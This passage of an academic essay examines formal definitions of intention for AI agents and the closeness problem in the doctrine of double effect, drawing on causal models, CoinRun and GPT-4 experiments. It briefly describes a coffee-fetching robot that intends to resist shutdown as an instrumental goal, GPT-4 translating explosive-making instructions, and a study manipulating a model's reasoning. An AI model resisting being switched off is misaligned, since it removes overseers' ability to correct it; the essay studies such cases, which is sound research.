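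The definition considers sets of outcomes because people can have several reasons for acting. If the bystander hates the workman at the switch, and his death is worth +1 to her instead of -1, throwing the switch is worth 5 + 1 = 6. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the rescue were guaranteed, 1 if the death were guaranteed, and 6 only if both were. She therefore intends both the death and the rescue, the verdict that Berreby and colleagues' program could not produce.

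If the effort of throwing the switch counts as −2 for her, though, the act is worth only 4. Guaranteeing the rescue is then enough to keep her from throwing it, so she no longer intends the death. This seems to me the right description of someone who would be glad of a death but would not go to that much trouble to bring it about.

In a harder variation by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. With our scores, turning the trolley is worth 5 + 10 - 1 = 14. Doing nothing is worth 5 if the rescue is guaranteed, 9 if the death is guaranteed, and 14 if both are, so the bystander intends both. They consider this the desired result, but the calculation assumes that she would also kill the man just to stop the bombing. Someone who accepts the doctrine might refuse to do that and still turn the trolley to save the five, and a utility that adds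 up lives cannot represent her.

### Outcomes that the agent cannot control

The doctrine is about intending a death, which is more specific than intending to affect whether someone dies. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether she lives, but he does not intend to kill her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step, in which the agent intends the value of the outcome that has the highest expected utility among those she considers possible. By this test, the surgeon intends the patient's survival even if the operation fails and she dies.

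In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues found two faults in this step. It can imply that an agent intends something she cannot influence, and that she does not intend what she acted to bring about. Their example is a program that recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program an even higher score, although nothing it recommends can make him fall asleep. Because the user falling asleep is the best possible outcome for the program, the 2018 definition implies that it intends him to "watch" by falling asleep and does not intend him to watch while awake.

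Ward and colleagues correct this by specifying the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. They call a complete assignment of values to the outside variables a setting. The agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂ from the reference set. She intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting e if there is a set Y of outcomes that contains O, and for each member of Y a set of settings (for O, one that contains e), such that

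V(π) ≤ V(π̂, Y as under π in those settings)

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would do. The intervention guarantees an outcome only in the chosen settings and leaves the ordinary equations in force everywhere else. When the user is asleep, he "watches" under every policy, so guaranteeing it there adds nothing. The minimal set leaves that setting out, and the program intends him to watch only when its recommendation makes the difference.

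It follows that an agent who intentionally causes an outcome believes that her decision is a cause of it. Ward and colleagues prove this for one of Halpern's more elaborate definitions of a cause. L = D for the bystander who wrongly thinks the side track loops back to the five, so the calculation is the same as for the footbridge and she intends the workman's death. A bystander who pushes a man without knowing that an automatic barrier would have stopped the trolley anyway also intends his death.

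The case of the man who has already swallowed a fatal poison is still a problem. He dies under every policy, so pushing him cannot count as intentionally causing his death unless the model has a variable for when or how he dies.

Attaching intentions to settings also creates a problem. Suppose the bystander on the footbridge thinks that pushing the man will certainly kill him but has only a 60% chance of stopping the trolley. Pushing is worth 0.6 × 5 - 1 = 2. If we guarantee his death in every setting, not pushing is also worth 2, so she intends his death on the 2018 definition. But under the newer definition we can guarantee his death only in the settings where his body stops the trolley, which makes not pushing worth 0.6 × (5 - 1) = 2.4. This exceeds the value of pushing, so the minimal set excludes the settings where his body doesn't stop the trolley. If the push fails and all six people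 die, the newer definition therefore implies that she did not intentionally kill the man.

That is hard to accept, and it fits badly with the requirement, which Ward and colleagues take from the legal scholar Hal Ashton, that intent should not depend on success. A designer can avoid the problem by forbidding any policy under which the agent intends the harm in at least one setting. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that also avoids it, in which an agent intends the effects whose absence would make her consider her action a failure. If the man had missed the track, the bystander would have considered the push a failure, whether or not the man's body would have stopped the trolley.

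Both formal definitions cover what lawyers call direct intent, which excludes side effects even when they are almost certain. The law sometimes counts such side effects as indirectly intended, as in Ashton's example of someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it, killing the people on board. Direct intent is the right notion for the doctrine, which has to separate intending from foreseeing. The bombing can still be impermissible under the doctrine's proportion condition, as is the conduct of Foot's oil merchants.

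### Two men and the choice of alternatives

The but-for test permits a bystander to push two men when either would have stopped the trolley, but the intention test does not. With L = D₁ ∨ D₂, pushing both is worth 5 - 2 = 3. Now suppose the first man's death is guaranteed and nobody is pushed. The trolley stops, the second man lives, and the outcome is worth 5 - 1 = 4. Since 3 ≤ 4, the bystander intends the first death, and by the same calculation she intends the second. There is no need to test sets of harms, because the test starts from a world in which neither man has died.

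The verdict can change if she could also have pushed just one man, which is worth 4. The 2018 definition compares her act with the best alternative in the reference set. Pushing one man is already better than pushing two (3 ≤ 4), even when no outcomes are guaranteed. The empty set of outcomes therefore satisfies the inequality, so no larger set is minimal. Under this definition, she intends nothing when she kills one more man than necessary.

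Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeler leave alternatives out of the reference set. If the set contains only doing nothing, she again intends both deaths. They introduced this option to handle the case of a philanthropist, Daniel, who can fund either 5 schools and 4 clinics or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either program costs him 1. He picks the first, which is worth 5 + 4 - 1 = 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second program would be worth 5 + 5 - 1 = 9, so he would switch. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, he would not. Comparing the two programs therefore implies that he intends to support only schools, whereas comparing the first with doing nothing gives the natural answer, that he intends to support both.

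Ward and colleagues' definition requires only that some alternative satisfy the inequality. If we check minimality against that same alternative, we can compare pushing two men with doing nothing, even when pushing one was possible, and both deaths then count as intended.

A reference set with too few alternatives can also hide an intention. In another example by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone saves George when he could have saved Tom and Jim instead, but saving those two would have ruined his new shoes. If we compare his act only with doing nothing, we conclude only that he intended to save George. If we add the option of saving the other two, we also conclude that he intended to keep his shoes clean. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the right thing to do, so the choice of alternatives is partly a moral one.

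Searching for minimal sets can take a long time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is harder than checking a plan, which is co-NP-complete. But they point out that only a few outcomes usually matter to an agent, and if the number of those outcomes has a fixed limit, the search takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

### The path from decision to utility

A diagram of the model can rule out some intentions without any arithmetic. The diagram includes a variable U for the agent's utility and has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from her decision to U.

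This follows from the minimality requirement. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to U, guaranteeing it doesn't change what the agent gets. Either way, one could drop the outcome from the set without affecting the inequality, so the set was not minimal. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob doesn't care about the car, so no arrow leads from it to U, and he cannot have intended to destroy it.

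A path from the action through the outcome to the agent's utility is necessary for intention but not sufficient. At the switch, the death lies on the path A → D → U because the bystander cares about the workman, but she does not intend it. The path shows that the death matters to her, and the numbers show that it counts against throwing the switch. Oddly, it is easier to rule out intention for a callous bystander, because if she did not care about the workman, no arrow would lead from D to U. Ward and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any diagram with such a path, *some* choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome.

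On the footbridge, the path is A → D → L → U, and the death is a step toward the rescue. AI safety researchers call such a step an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot fetching coffee must get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. The robot intends each of these steps because it could skip any that were guaranteed, though its designers may have wanted only the coffee.

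The same condition on paths applies to an earlier concept, the instrumental control incentive, which Tom Everitt and colleagues defined in 2021. An agent has this incentive if controlling a variable would affect how well its best policies perform. The incentive depends on what would be useful to an agent in that situation, whereas intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. Designers can therefore use the diagram to identify which harms a system might come to intend, but not which ones it will intend.

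### Changing the world and watching the policy

Both definitions require knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral version for cases where these are unknown. An observer changes the real environment so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and if guaranteeing less would not have changed the policy, the agent behaviorally intends the outcome.

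This test can tell the two bombers apart. Suppose the Strategic Bomber values destroying the site at +5, the Terror Bomber values an early surrender at +5, and both value the deaths at -1. The Terror Bomber believes the deaths will cause the surrender. Each raid uses a little fuel.

| Environment | Strategic Bomber | Terror Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | attacks | attacks |
| The site is already in ruins, and no one has died | stays home | attacks |
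| The noncombatants are already dead, and the site still works | attacks | stays home |

The two agents act alike in the unmodified environment, so the observer has to create situations that might never come up otherwise. For a bombing raid, this is possible only in a simulator.

The test helps less with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's two driving systems, which share a utility function. If the systems also have the same beliefs and alternatives, choose optimally, and break ties in the same way, they have the same intentions under both of Ward and colleagues' definitions. Under these definitions, a system that intends to kill dogs must therefore differ from one that does not in what it values or believes.

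Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral version agrees with the original under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts the best policy in every altered environment, and it must prefer its actual policy to the alternative only when it gains strictly more from the actual one.

One half of the proof needs only the first assumption. If the agent changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one in the altered environment. The old policy is worth as much there as in the original environment, because it would have produced the guaranteed outcome anyway. The new policy in the altered environment is therefore worth at least as much as the old policy in the original one.

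The other half needs the second assumption because of ties like the one on the footbridge. When the man's death is guaranteed, pushing and not pushing are both worth 4. An optimal agent could still push, so an observer might see no change even though the agent intends the death by the original definition. The second assumption rules this out by making the agent stop pushing. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses the definition by Ward and colleagues, overlooks this difference. It first defines an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it makes an alternative equally preferable, then restates this as a test of whether the agent would have chosen differently. The death on the footbridge is intended under the first version, but under the second that depends on what the agent does when it is indifferent.

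### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioral test with existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent ignored it and kept going to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent had not intended to get the coin. They conclude that another agent, trained with coins in many places, had intended to get it, because that agent did change its route.

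The demonstration does not apply the definition strictly. Putting a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will get it whatever route it takes. The second agent changed its route to reach the coin, not because it would get the coin anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every minimal set, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

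CoinRun also shows that judging intention from a system's design can mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* assesses intent at the design level, counting an outcome as intended if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. The people who trained the first CoinRun agent wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the right.

The other demonstrations used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced with much more capable ones. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he also wrote that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

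They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. In another version, the instructions explained that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user toward "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it, as one would expect if "monkey" was an instrumental goal. These are single exchanges, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

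In the last demonstration, the test gives a doubtful result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 translated it into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the response, so a naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives.

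Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have represented the French text as being about C-4 until the English sentence named it, in which case the intervention changed its beliefs as well as the outcome. Or it may have understood the text already, and the sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. In that case, they think, the first translation may have been intentional after all.

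Neither explanation makes the refusal good evidence of an aim to teach. An agent with that aim would lose its reason to translate once the user knew the recipe, but that would not give it a reason to refuse. As a control, the observer could add a sentence that names C-4 without implying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would explain the change better than the guarantee does.

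Later work on language models gives more reason for such controls. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning as it chose moves on a grid and appended one sentence. Some sentences asserted that the model's second choice was correct, some supported its first choice, and some named no move. For the first kind, the paper analyzed 201 cases in which the inserted move differed from the one the model eventually made. The model switched to the inserted move every time when its confidence had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence had been at least 0.95. The inserted sentence gave no reason for the move and guaranteed no outcome. It was added to the model's own reasoning rather than a user's message, so the rates may not carry over, but they show that a change of response can be weak evidence of intention.

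An observer also has to decide what counts as a change, since a language model can word the same advice in many ways. Ward and colleagues counted a response as changed if its meaning was different. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a more systematic method. It assigns the observed response to a category of meaning, such as "recommends calling an ambulance", and infers which random influences could have led to that category. It then works out which category the same influences would produce in the altered situation and generates a response to match. This would help separate a change of policy from a change of wording, if the categories are suitable.

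### When the agent has no model of causes

The behavioral test also requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's, which is hard to check. If the models differ, the observer may guarantee one thing while the agent responds to another, as in the translation example. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly defines the harm an AI expects from a decision in terms of the AI's internal model, which need not be accurate.

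Some agents may have no causal model. A model-free learner finds out by trial and error which actions lead to reward in which situations, without learning to predict what its actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* considers whether such an agent could meet Duff's legal definition, under which someone acts with an intention if she wants a result, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. An agent that gets a reward for a result could be said to want it, and training makes the agent more likely to choose whatever brings the result about. The definition does not explicitly require planning. But the agent cannot work out in advance whether a result is possible from its current state, so it is doubtful that it believes its action might bring the result about.

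For the doctrine, this matters most when the harm is a means. A model-free agent that has learned to push men off footbridges may have no variable for the man's death, only a high value for pushing, so the subjective definition can't be applied to it. An observer can still run the behavioral test, but an agent that has never encountered a trolley that stopped by itself may keep pushing even when the rescue is guaranteed. Under that test, it would count as intending neither the death nor the rescue.

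*Hyperintensional Intention* uses no causal model. Its logic omits several rules under which intending something would also mean intending its side effects. But the logic has no operator for belief, which the paper leaves to future work, so it cannot yet represent a bystander who is mistaken about where the track goes.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, treats the formal definition of intention as an open problem and measures intention by degrees. An agent shows commitment to a goal if, from some point on, its "intention quotient" stays high and drops significantly only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or no longer can. Foot's judge and driver would differ on this measure, because only the judge would keep trying if his victim survived.

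## When the harm is redescribed as something other than the means

Every footbridge model so far has used one variable for both the trolley hitting the man and the man dying. The bystander needs the collision but not the death, because the man would stop the trolley even if he somehow survived. She could therefore claim, perhaps sincerely, that she intended only to put a heavy body in the way and that his death was a side effect. If we accept her claim, the doctrine permits the act that people most often use it to condemn.

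This is the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the worry behind it, that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

### Bennett's terror bomber

Jonathan Bennett gave the argument its best-known form in "Morality and Consequences" (1981), published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He began by looking for a test of what a bomber intends. We could ask the bomber whether he would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die, but his answer depends on which of his other beliefs we change along with that one.

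- If we change nothing else, both bombers go ahead. The terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale, and the tactical bomber still believes that his will destroy the factory.
- If we change every belief that is causally connected with the deaths, both stay home. The terror bomber no longer expects morale to fall. The tactical bomber thinks that nothing could destroy the factory without killing civilians, so he now expects the factory to survive.
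- If we change only his beliefs about what the deaths would lead to, the terror bomber stays home and the tactical bomber goes ahead.

Bennett adopted the last version. Intervening on the deaths in a causal model also leaves their causes unchanged, so his argument could undermine the formal tests too.

The terror bomber wants the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that many civilians have died. Bennett argued that this requires their bodies to be "inoperative" only for that long. If the civilians came back to life after the surrender, the plan would still have worked. The bomber therefore intends them to seem dead until the war ends, and merely foresees that they will stay dead afterward. Their deaths involve both, and Bennett assumed that a person intends a combination of things only if he intends each of them, so on his argument the bomber does not intend their deaths.

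Bennett also had an ordinary example for readers who think that coming back to life is a cheat. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. He knows that the union will never re-form, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. It is natural to say that he intended to put the union out of action for a month and only foresaw that it would be gone for good. A rule against splitting "forever" into "for a while" and "afterward" would avoid the strange result about the bomber, but it would also misdescribe what the politician intended.

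The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested a limit on such splitting. If an agent has never thought of the difference between seeming dead and being dead, we shouldn't conclude that he intends one without the other. This limit applies only to bombers who haven't thought of the difference. Asking a bomber Bennett's question is enough to make him think of it, so asking could change the answer.

Bennett rejected his own result as absurd. He concluded that the notion of a harm "intended as a means" lacks a clear enough basis to carry moral weight. Elizabeth Anscombe had dismissed worries about borderline cases by arguing that twilight doesn't stop anyone from telling day from night. Bennett replied that his difficulty was "less like twilight than like a blazing sun in a black, star-studded sky".

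McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls Bennett's standard the narrow conception of an intended means. On this conception, an agent needs to intend only what she believes is minimally necessary for her end. McMahan points out that hardly anyone strictly needs another person to die, so the doctrine would forbid very little. Even a man who murders his uncle for the inheritance needs only for the lawyers to believe the uncle is dead.

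### Splitting the collision from the death

The footbridge version of the argument doesn't require anyone to come back to life. Let B be 1 if the trolley hits the man's body on the track. A is again the push, D the man's death and L the rescue of the five. The equations are

B = A  
D = B  
L = B

The bystander's utility is still 5L - D, so pushing is worth 4. In the earlier model, guaranteeing the death made not pushing worth 4 too, and the death counted as intended. The new model gives these values for not pushing:

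| What an intervention guarantees | B | D | L | Value of not pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The death | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| The collision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The rescue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The death and the rescue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If only the death is certain, the trolley doesn't stop and the five die as well, so not pushing is worth -1. Making either the collision or the rescue certain raises the value to at least 4, so the bystander intends both. Every set that includes the death and reaches 4 would still reach 4 without it, so she does not intend the death.

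The split also lets the push pass HERA's means condition if the collision has utility 0. The plan checker deletes "the man is dead" from the effects of the push but leaves "the man is on the track", so the plan still reaches its goal. With or without the split, the man falls, the trolley hits him, and he dies.

The old and new variables correspond to different experiments. A fatal heart attack on the bridge would guarantee D in the new model, but the bystander would still have a reason to push the man's corpse onto the track. If he instead fell onto the track by himself, that would guarantee the old combined variable, and she would have no reason to do anything. An observer who used the behavioral test from *The Reasons that Agents Act* would have to decide which of these events counts as guaranteeing his death. The test assumes that the observer and the agent share a model, but that doesn't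 settle the choice, because they could share either one.

A finer model also makes the footbridge look exactly like the switch. Let T be 1 if the trolley is on the side track. The switch equations become

T = A  
D = T  
L = T

These are the footbridge equations with T in place of B, and the utilities are the same, so a test that uses only the equations and the utilities must give both acts the same verdict.

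A designer can cause the opposite mistake by using too few variables. Suppose she merges T and D into "the trolley turns and kills the workman". The five then live exactly when this combined variable is true, as in the original footbridge model, so the switch case fails both the but-for and intention tests.

### Removing the whole man

The equations in the finer models leave out the fact that the body can't be on the track without the man, while the trolley can be on the side track without the workman. The entity-removal test, which deletes every formula that names the victim, depends on this difference. "P3's body is on the track" names P3 just as "P3 is dead" does, so the test deletes both. It therefore still forbids the push, however finely the designer divides up the harm, and still permits the switch.

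A causal model can include the same idea. Let M be 1 if the man is there, on the bridge in one case and on the side track in the other. For the footbridge, let

B = A ∧ M  
D = B  
L = B

and for the switch, let

T = A  
D = T ∧ M  
L = T

If A is 1 and we set M to 0, the five die in the footbridge model and live in the switch model. We call this the absence test.

Redescription can sometimes defeat entity removal. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a variant that also removes any other name that the axioms prove to refer to the victim, so calling P3 "the tall stranger" makes no difference. But the designer could list his body as a separate object, named, say, "weight 7". No axiom makes the weight identical to the man, so it stays on the track after the test removes him, and it stops the trolley.

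Showing that the harm is a means is harder for the terror bomber than for the pusher, because the raid works through the enemy's beliefs and a trolley has none. Removing every formula that names the civilians also removes "the enemy believes that the civilians are in the city", so nothing frightens the enemy and the raid is forbidden under that test. The absence test leaves the enemy's belief in place unless an equation makes it depend on whether the civilians are there. In McMahan's variation, the civilians hide in deep shelters without their government's knowledge, and the raid frightens the government anyway. If we model their absence in that way, their deaths count as a side effect.

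The robustness of the entity-removal test also leads to false alarms. The test flags an act whenever a person contributes to a good effect and suffers a harm before it, regardless of how the harm relates to the contribution. It already misclassified the nausea of a patient whom a drug later cures. Two cases that McMahan wrote for a different purpose show how many other acts it would flag. In one, someone asks his wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up the car windows, knowing there is a one-in-a-million chance of lightning, and lightning kills the uncle. Suppose the uncle had just closed the last window and the car stayed dry. Without him the windows would have stayed open, so the test classifies his death as a means to a dry car.

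In the other case, a court summons someone for jury duty, which restricts her liberty. The court can't reach a verdict without jurors, so her loss of liberty counts as a means to the verdict. Under the test, the same objection would apply if she caught flu from her children during the trial. A robot that strictly followed the test could hardly ask anyone for help.

### Counting inseparable effects as intended

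Foot discussed closeness in her 1967 article, using the case of a party of cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". But she expected defenders of the doctrine to have considerable difficulty saying how close an effect must be to someone's aim to count as part of it.

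Perhaps the connection has to be logical. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, whom Gould quotes, thinks it logically absurd that someone could intend to decapitate a living person or cut him into small pieces without intending his death. A modeler can follow a similar rule by merging two variables if no intervention could change one without changing the other. "The man is in small pieces" and "the man is dead" would become one variable, so the cavers would intend his death.

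The rule doesn't help with the footbridge case. A person can survive being hit by a trolley, so the collision and the death may have separate variables. The rule doesn't help with the terror bomber either, because people can seem dead without being dead. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (*Criminal Law and Philosophy*, 2023) describes a "sophisticated" terror bomber for whom the deaths are a side effect of making the civilians appear dead.

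A causal connection would cover more cases. If people intend whatever they know their means will certainly bring about, the pusher and the terror bomber both intend to kill. But so does the bystander at the switch, since she knows that the diverted trolley will kill the workman. Roderick Chisholm's weaker principle, which Gould also discusses, implies that a person who intends one thing, knowing that another will come with it, intends the combination of the two, though not necessarily the second by itself. This is true of both the pusher and the bystander, so the principle doesn't distinguish them either.

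McMahan argues that the appeal to closeness would also rule out acts that defenders of the doctrine want to permit. Suppose a woman can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him from close range. Followers of Aquinas would allow that she intends only to incapacitate him, although she knows he will die. But killing him is about as close to incapacitating him as killing civilians is to making them seem dead. If closeness makes the terror bomber's killings intentional, it probably makes her killing of the attacker intentional too.

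Charles Fried tried to avoid any measure of closeness by arguing that stabbing or crushing a person just *is* harming him. Bennett answered that an agent can intend an act under one description and not under another. A man who kills his wife by pulling a trigger may have intended to pull it without intending to kill her. In a similar example from McMahan, a terror bomber doesn't know that his cousins are among the civilians, so he intends to bomb the civilians but not his cousins.

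The bomber case also has a simpler reply. Pruss argues in *Plans and their Accomplishment* that the bomber has chosen to make the civilians seem dead by making them dead, and therefore intends their deaths. This amounts to a model in which the raid causes the deaths, the deaths cause the appearance of death, and the appearance causes the surrender. If the surrender is worth 5 and the deaths are worth -1, the raid is worth 4. The deaths count as intended because, if they were guaranteed anyway, staying home would also be worth 4 and the raid would be no better.

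This seems right for a bomber who has no other way to produce the appearance. But one could also model the raid as causing wrecked bodies, which then cause the deaths and the appearance separately. On that model the deaths are no longer part of the means, as on the footbridge. The pusher's critics couldn't use Pruss's reply either, since the man doesn't stop the trolley by being dead. Pruss concedes that the reply won't answer more sophisticated cases.

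A more promising repair is to count the collision itself as a harm. Bennett suggested something similar for anyone who accepted his argument but still wanted to condemn the terror bomber. The bomber does intend that civilians' bodies should disintegrate for a long time. In the footbridge case, suppose that being hit counts -0.2 and dying counts a further -0.8, so the total is still +4. A bad effect now causes the rescue, so HERA's means condition forbids the push in the split model.

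The repair works less well if the doctrine gives extra weight to harms that are means. With the factor of six used earlier to illustrate Rothfus's approach, the push scores 5 - (6 × 0.2) - 0.8 = +3, up from -1 when the whole death counted as a means. A follower of this rule would object to the injury as intended but treat the death as a side effect, and so would permit the push.

### Asking whether the agent uses the victim

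Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguished two ways of causing harm instead of trying to show that such agents intend it. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves someone in something because the involvement will serve the agent's purpose, and it contributes to harming that person. In indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends an involvement that doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn held that direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

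Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency gives the traditional verdicts in both the trolley and bomber cases. The pusher deliberately puts the man in the trolley's path, and this kills him, so her agency is direct whether or not she intends his death. The bystander at the switch doesn't need the workman for her purpose, so her agency is indirect. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he needs his bombs to hit the civilians, while the tactical bomber's is indirect because his plan would work just as well if the civilians were elsewhere.

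It also covers an example that Quinn attributed to David Lewis, in which enemy leaders watch from a distance and give up hope when they see a bomber's bombs explode over a city, an instant before the blast reaches anyone. The bomber doesn't need to affect the civilians physically, but he does need the bombs to explode over them, and Quinn counted that as involving them in something.

One could turn direct agency into a formal test with three requirements:

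- The agent intends an event that involves the person.
- The event would not serve the agent's end without that person.
- The person would not suffer the harm without the event.

In the split footbridge model, the collision meets all three requirements. At the switch, the bystander intends the trolley to be on the side track, and the workman would live if it weren't. But the turn would save the five even if the workman weren't there, so it fails the middle requirement. The juror's flu no longer causes a false alarm, because she would have caught it anyway, but the uncle's death and the juror's loss of liberty still do.

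Quinn dealt with cases like these by applying his principle only to acts that would violate a right regardless of the agent's intention. Asking an uncle to close the car windows violates no right. McMahan objected that this restriction also exempts some people who act wrongly. Suppose the nephew, wanting to inherit a fortune, sends his uncle out *hoping* that lightning will strike him. His request is the same as before and still violates no right, so Quinn's principle doesn't apply to it.

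Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem of closeness still arises. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse. Jack knows that one of the drunk drivers racing in the area will hit Sam, and Sam is killed. Sam's departure serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death, so this counts as direct agency under Quinn's definition. Yet Jack's motives resemble the tactical bomber's, since he has no use for anything that happens to Sam on the road.

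Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the precise aspect of the involvement that serves the agent. Sam's absence from the library served Jack, but the drive killed Sam. The terror bomber could then argue that only the *appearance* of death serves him, and that special effects might have produced it without killing anyone. To distinguish the bomber from Jack, we would need to say how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected, which is the question Quinn wanted to avoid. This defense is weaker for the pusher, because the collision that stops the trolley also kills the man.

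Fischer and colleagues also change Lewis's example so that an optical illusion convinces the enemy leaders that the city is gone. The illusion arises as the plane begins its final approach, after which the bombs drop automatically. The bomber needs the approach but doesn't need to involve the civilians in anything, so his agency is indirect. This hardly seems to make the killings easier to justify.

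### The soldier and the grenade

Defenders of the doctrine often use it to explain why a soldier may throw himself on a live grenade to shield his comrades. They count his death as a side effect of the shielding, which distinguishes him from someone who commits suicide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Shelly Kagan. If someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to the soldier as a means of saving the others, so we should also say that a soldier who jumps intends the harm to himself as a means.

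In both versions, the soldier's body covers the grenade, which saves his comrades and kills him. If B is the body on the grenade, D is his death and L is his comrades' survival, the equations are the same as in the split footbridge model.

Kagan's judgment supports the view that the pusher uses the man on the bridge. But if the doctrine is about direct agency, the soldier's jump is direct agency too, and the doctrine cannot explain why he may do it. The natural explanation is that he is entitled to give up his own life. Quinn could accept this, since the soldier violates nobody's rights, but a program would then need information about consent as well as causes. The encyclopedia raises the same problem for lethal self-defense, where many people think direct agency is permissible even though the attacker has not agreed to be killed.

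### Nelkin and Rickless's version

Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, keep Quinn's distinction but limit where it applies. Their principle applies when someone must suffer harm for a good to come about and the agent foresees the harm. In those cases, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. They base the principle on a right that doesn't depend on the act violating some other right.

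The push and the terror raid remain direct agency. Jack's trick falls outside the principle, because nobody had to die for him to talk to Mary. Fischer and colleagues give another pair of cases. In one, we send the unsuspecting Mary to carry a box that we know contains a bomb away from some valuable books. In the other, we send her to put the books in a protective steel case, but she forgets her instructions and carries off the bomb. She dies in both, and Quinn's account makes our conduct easier to justify in the second because of her mistake. But the same limit excludes both cases, because we could have saved the books without harming anyone by sending a robot.

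The change in the underlying right answers part of McMahan's objection. Quinn thought that intention only makes the violation of an existing right worse, so he could not claim that the hopeful nephew violates a right against being used. Nelkin and Rickless can say that being used is a wrong in itself. They still have trouble with the bomber who relies on the optical illusion. He foresees deaths he can't avoid if he goes ahead, but he doesn't use the people who die.

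Their version is no longer a defense of the claim that the pusher intends to kill. In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Nelkin and Rickless argued that solutions to the closeness problem fall short. They also criticized the idea that the doctrine works because it is wrong to aim at evil. This explanation is circular if "evil" means something wrong, and if it means something bad for a person, aiming at it doesn't always seem wrong. For example, a dentist may have to cause pain to find out which tooth is hurting.

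Philosophers still dispute the closeness problem. Joshua Stuchlik replied to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) and tried again to answer the objection in *The Closeness Problem* (2021). In *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, Lee surveys the different formulations of the problem and argues that the strongest is a dilemma that nobody has solved.

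### Choosing the variables and checking the verdict

Until someone solves this problem, people who build or audit a system need to stop a convenient choice of variables from deciding the case. The most basic precaution is that neither the agent nor anyone who wants its action approved should choose the variables. A reviewer can still use the agent's beliefs about what causes what, which the intention test requires, but the reviewer should decide which harms the model includes and which people each event involves. *What have I done?* gives some philosophical support for this division by arguing that intentions are essentially public, so an agent doesn't have private authority over what it was doing.

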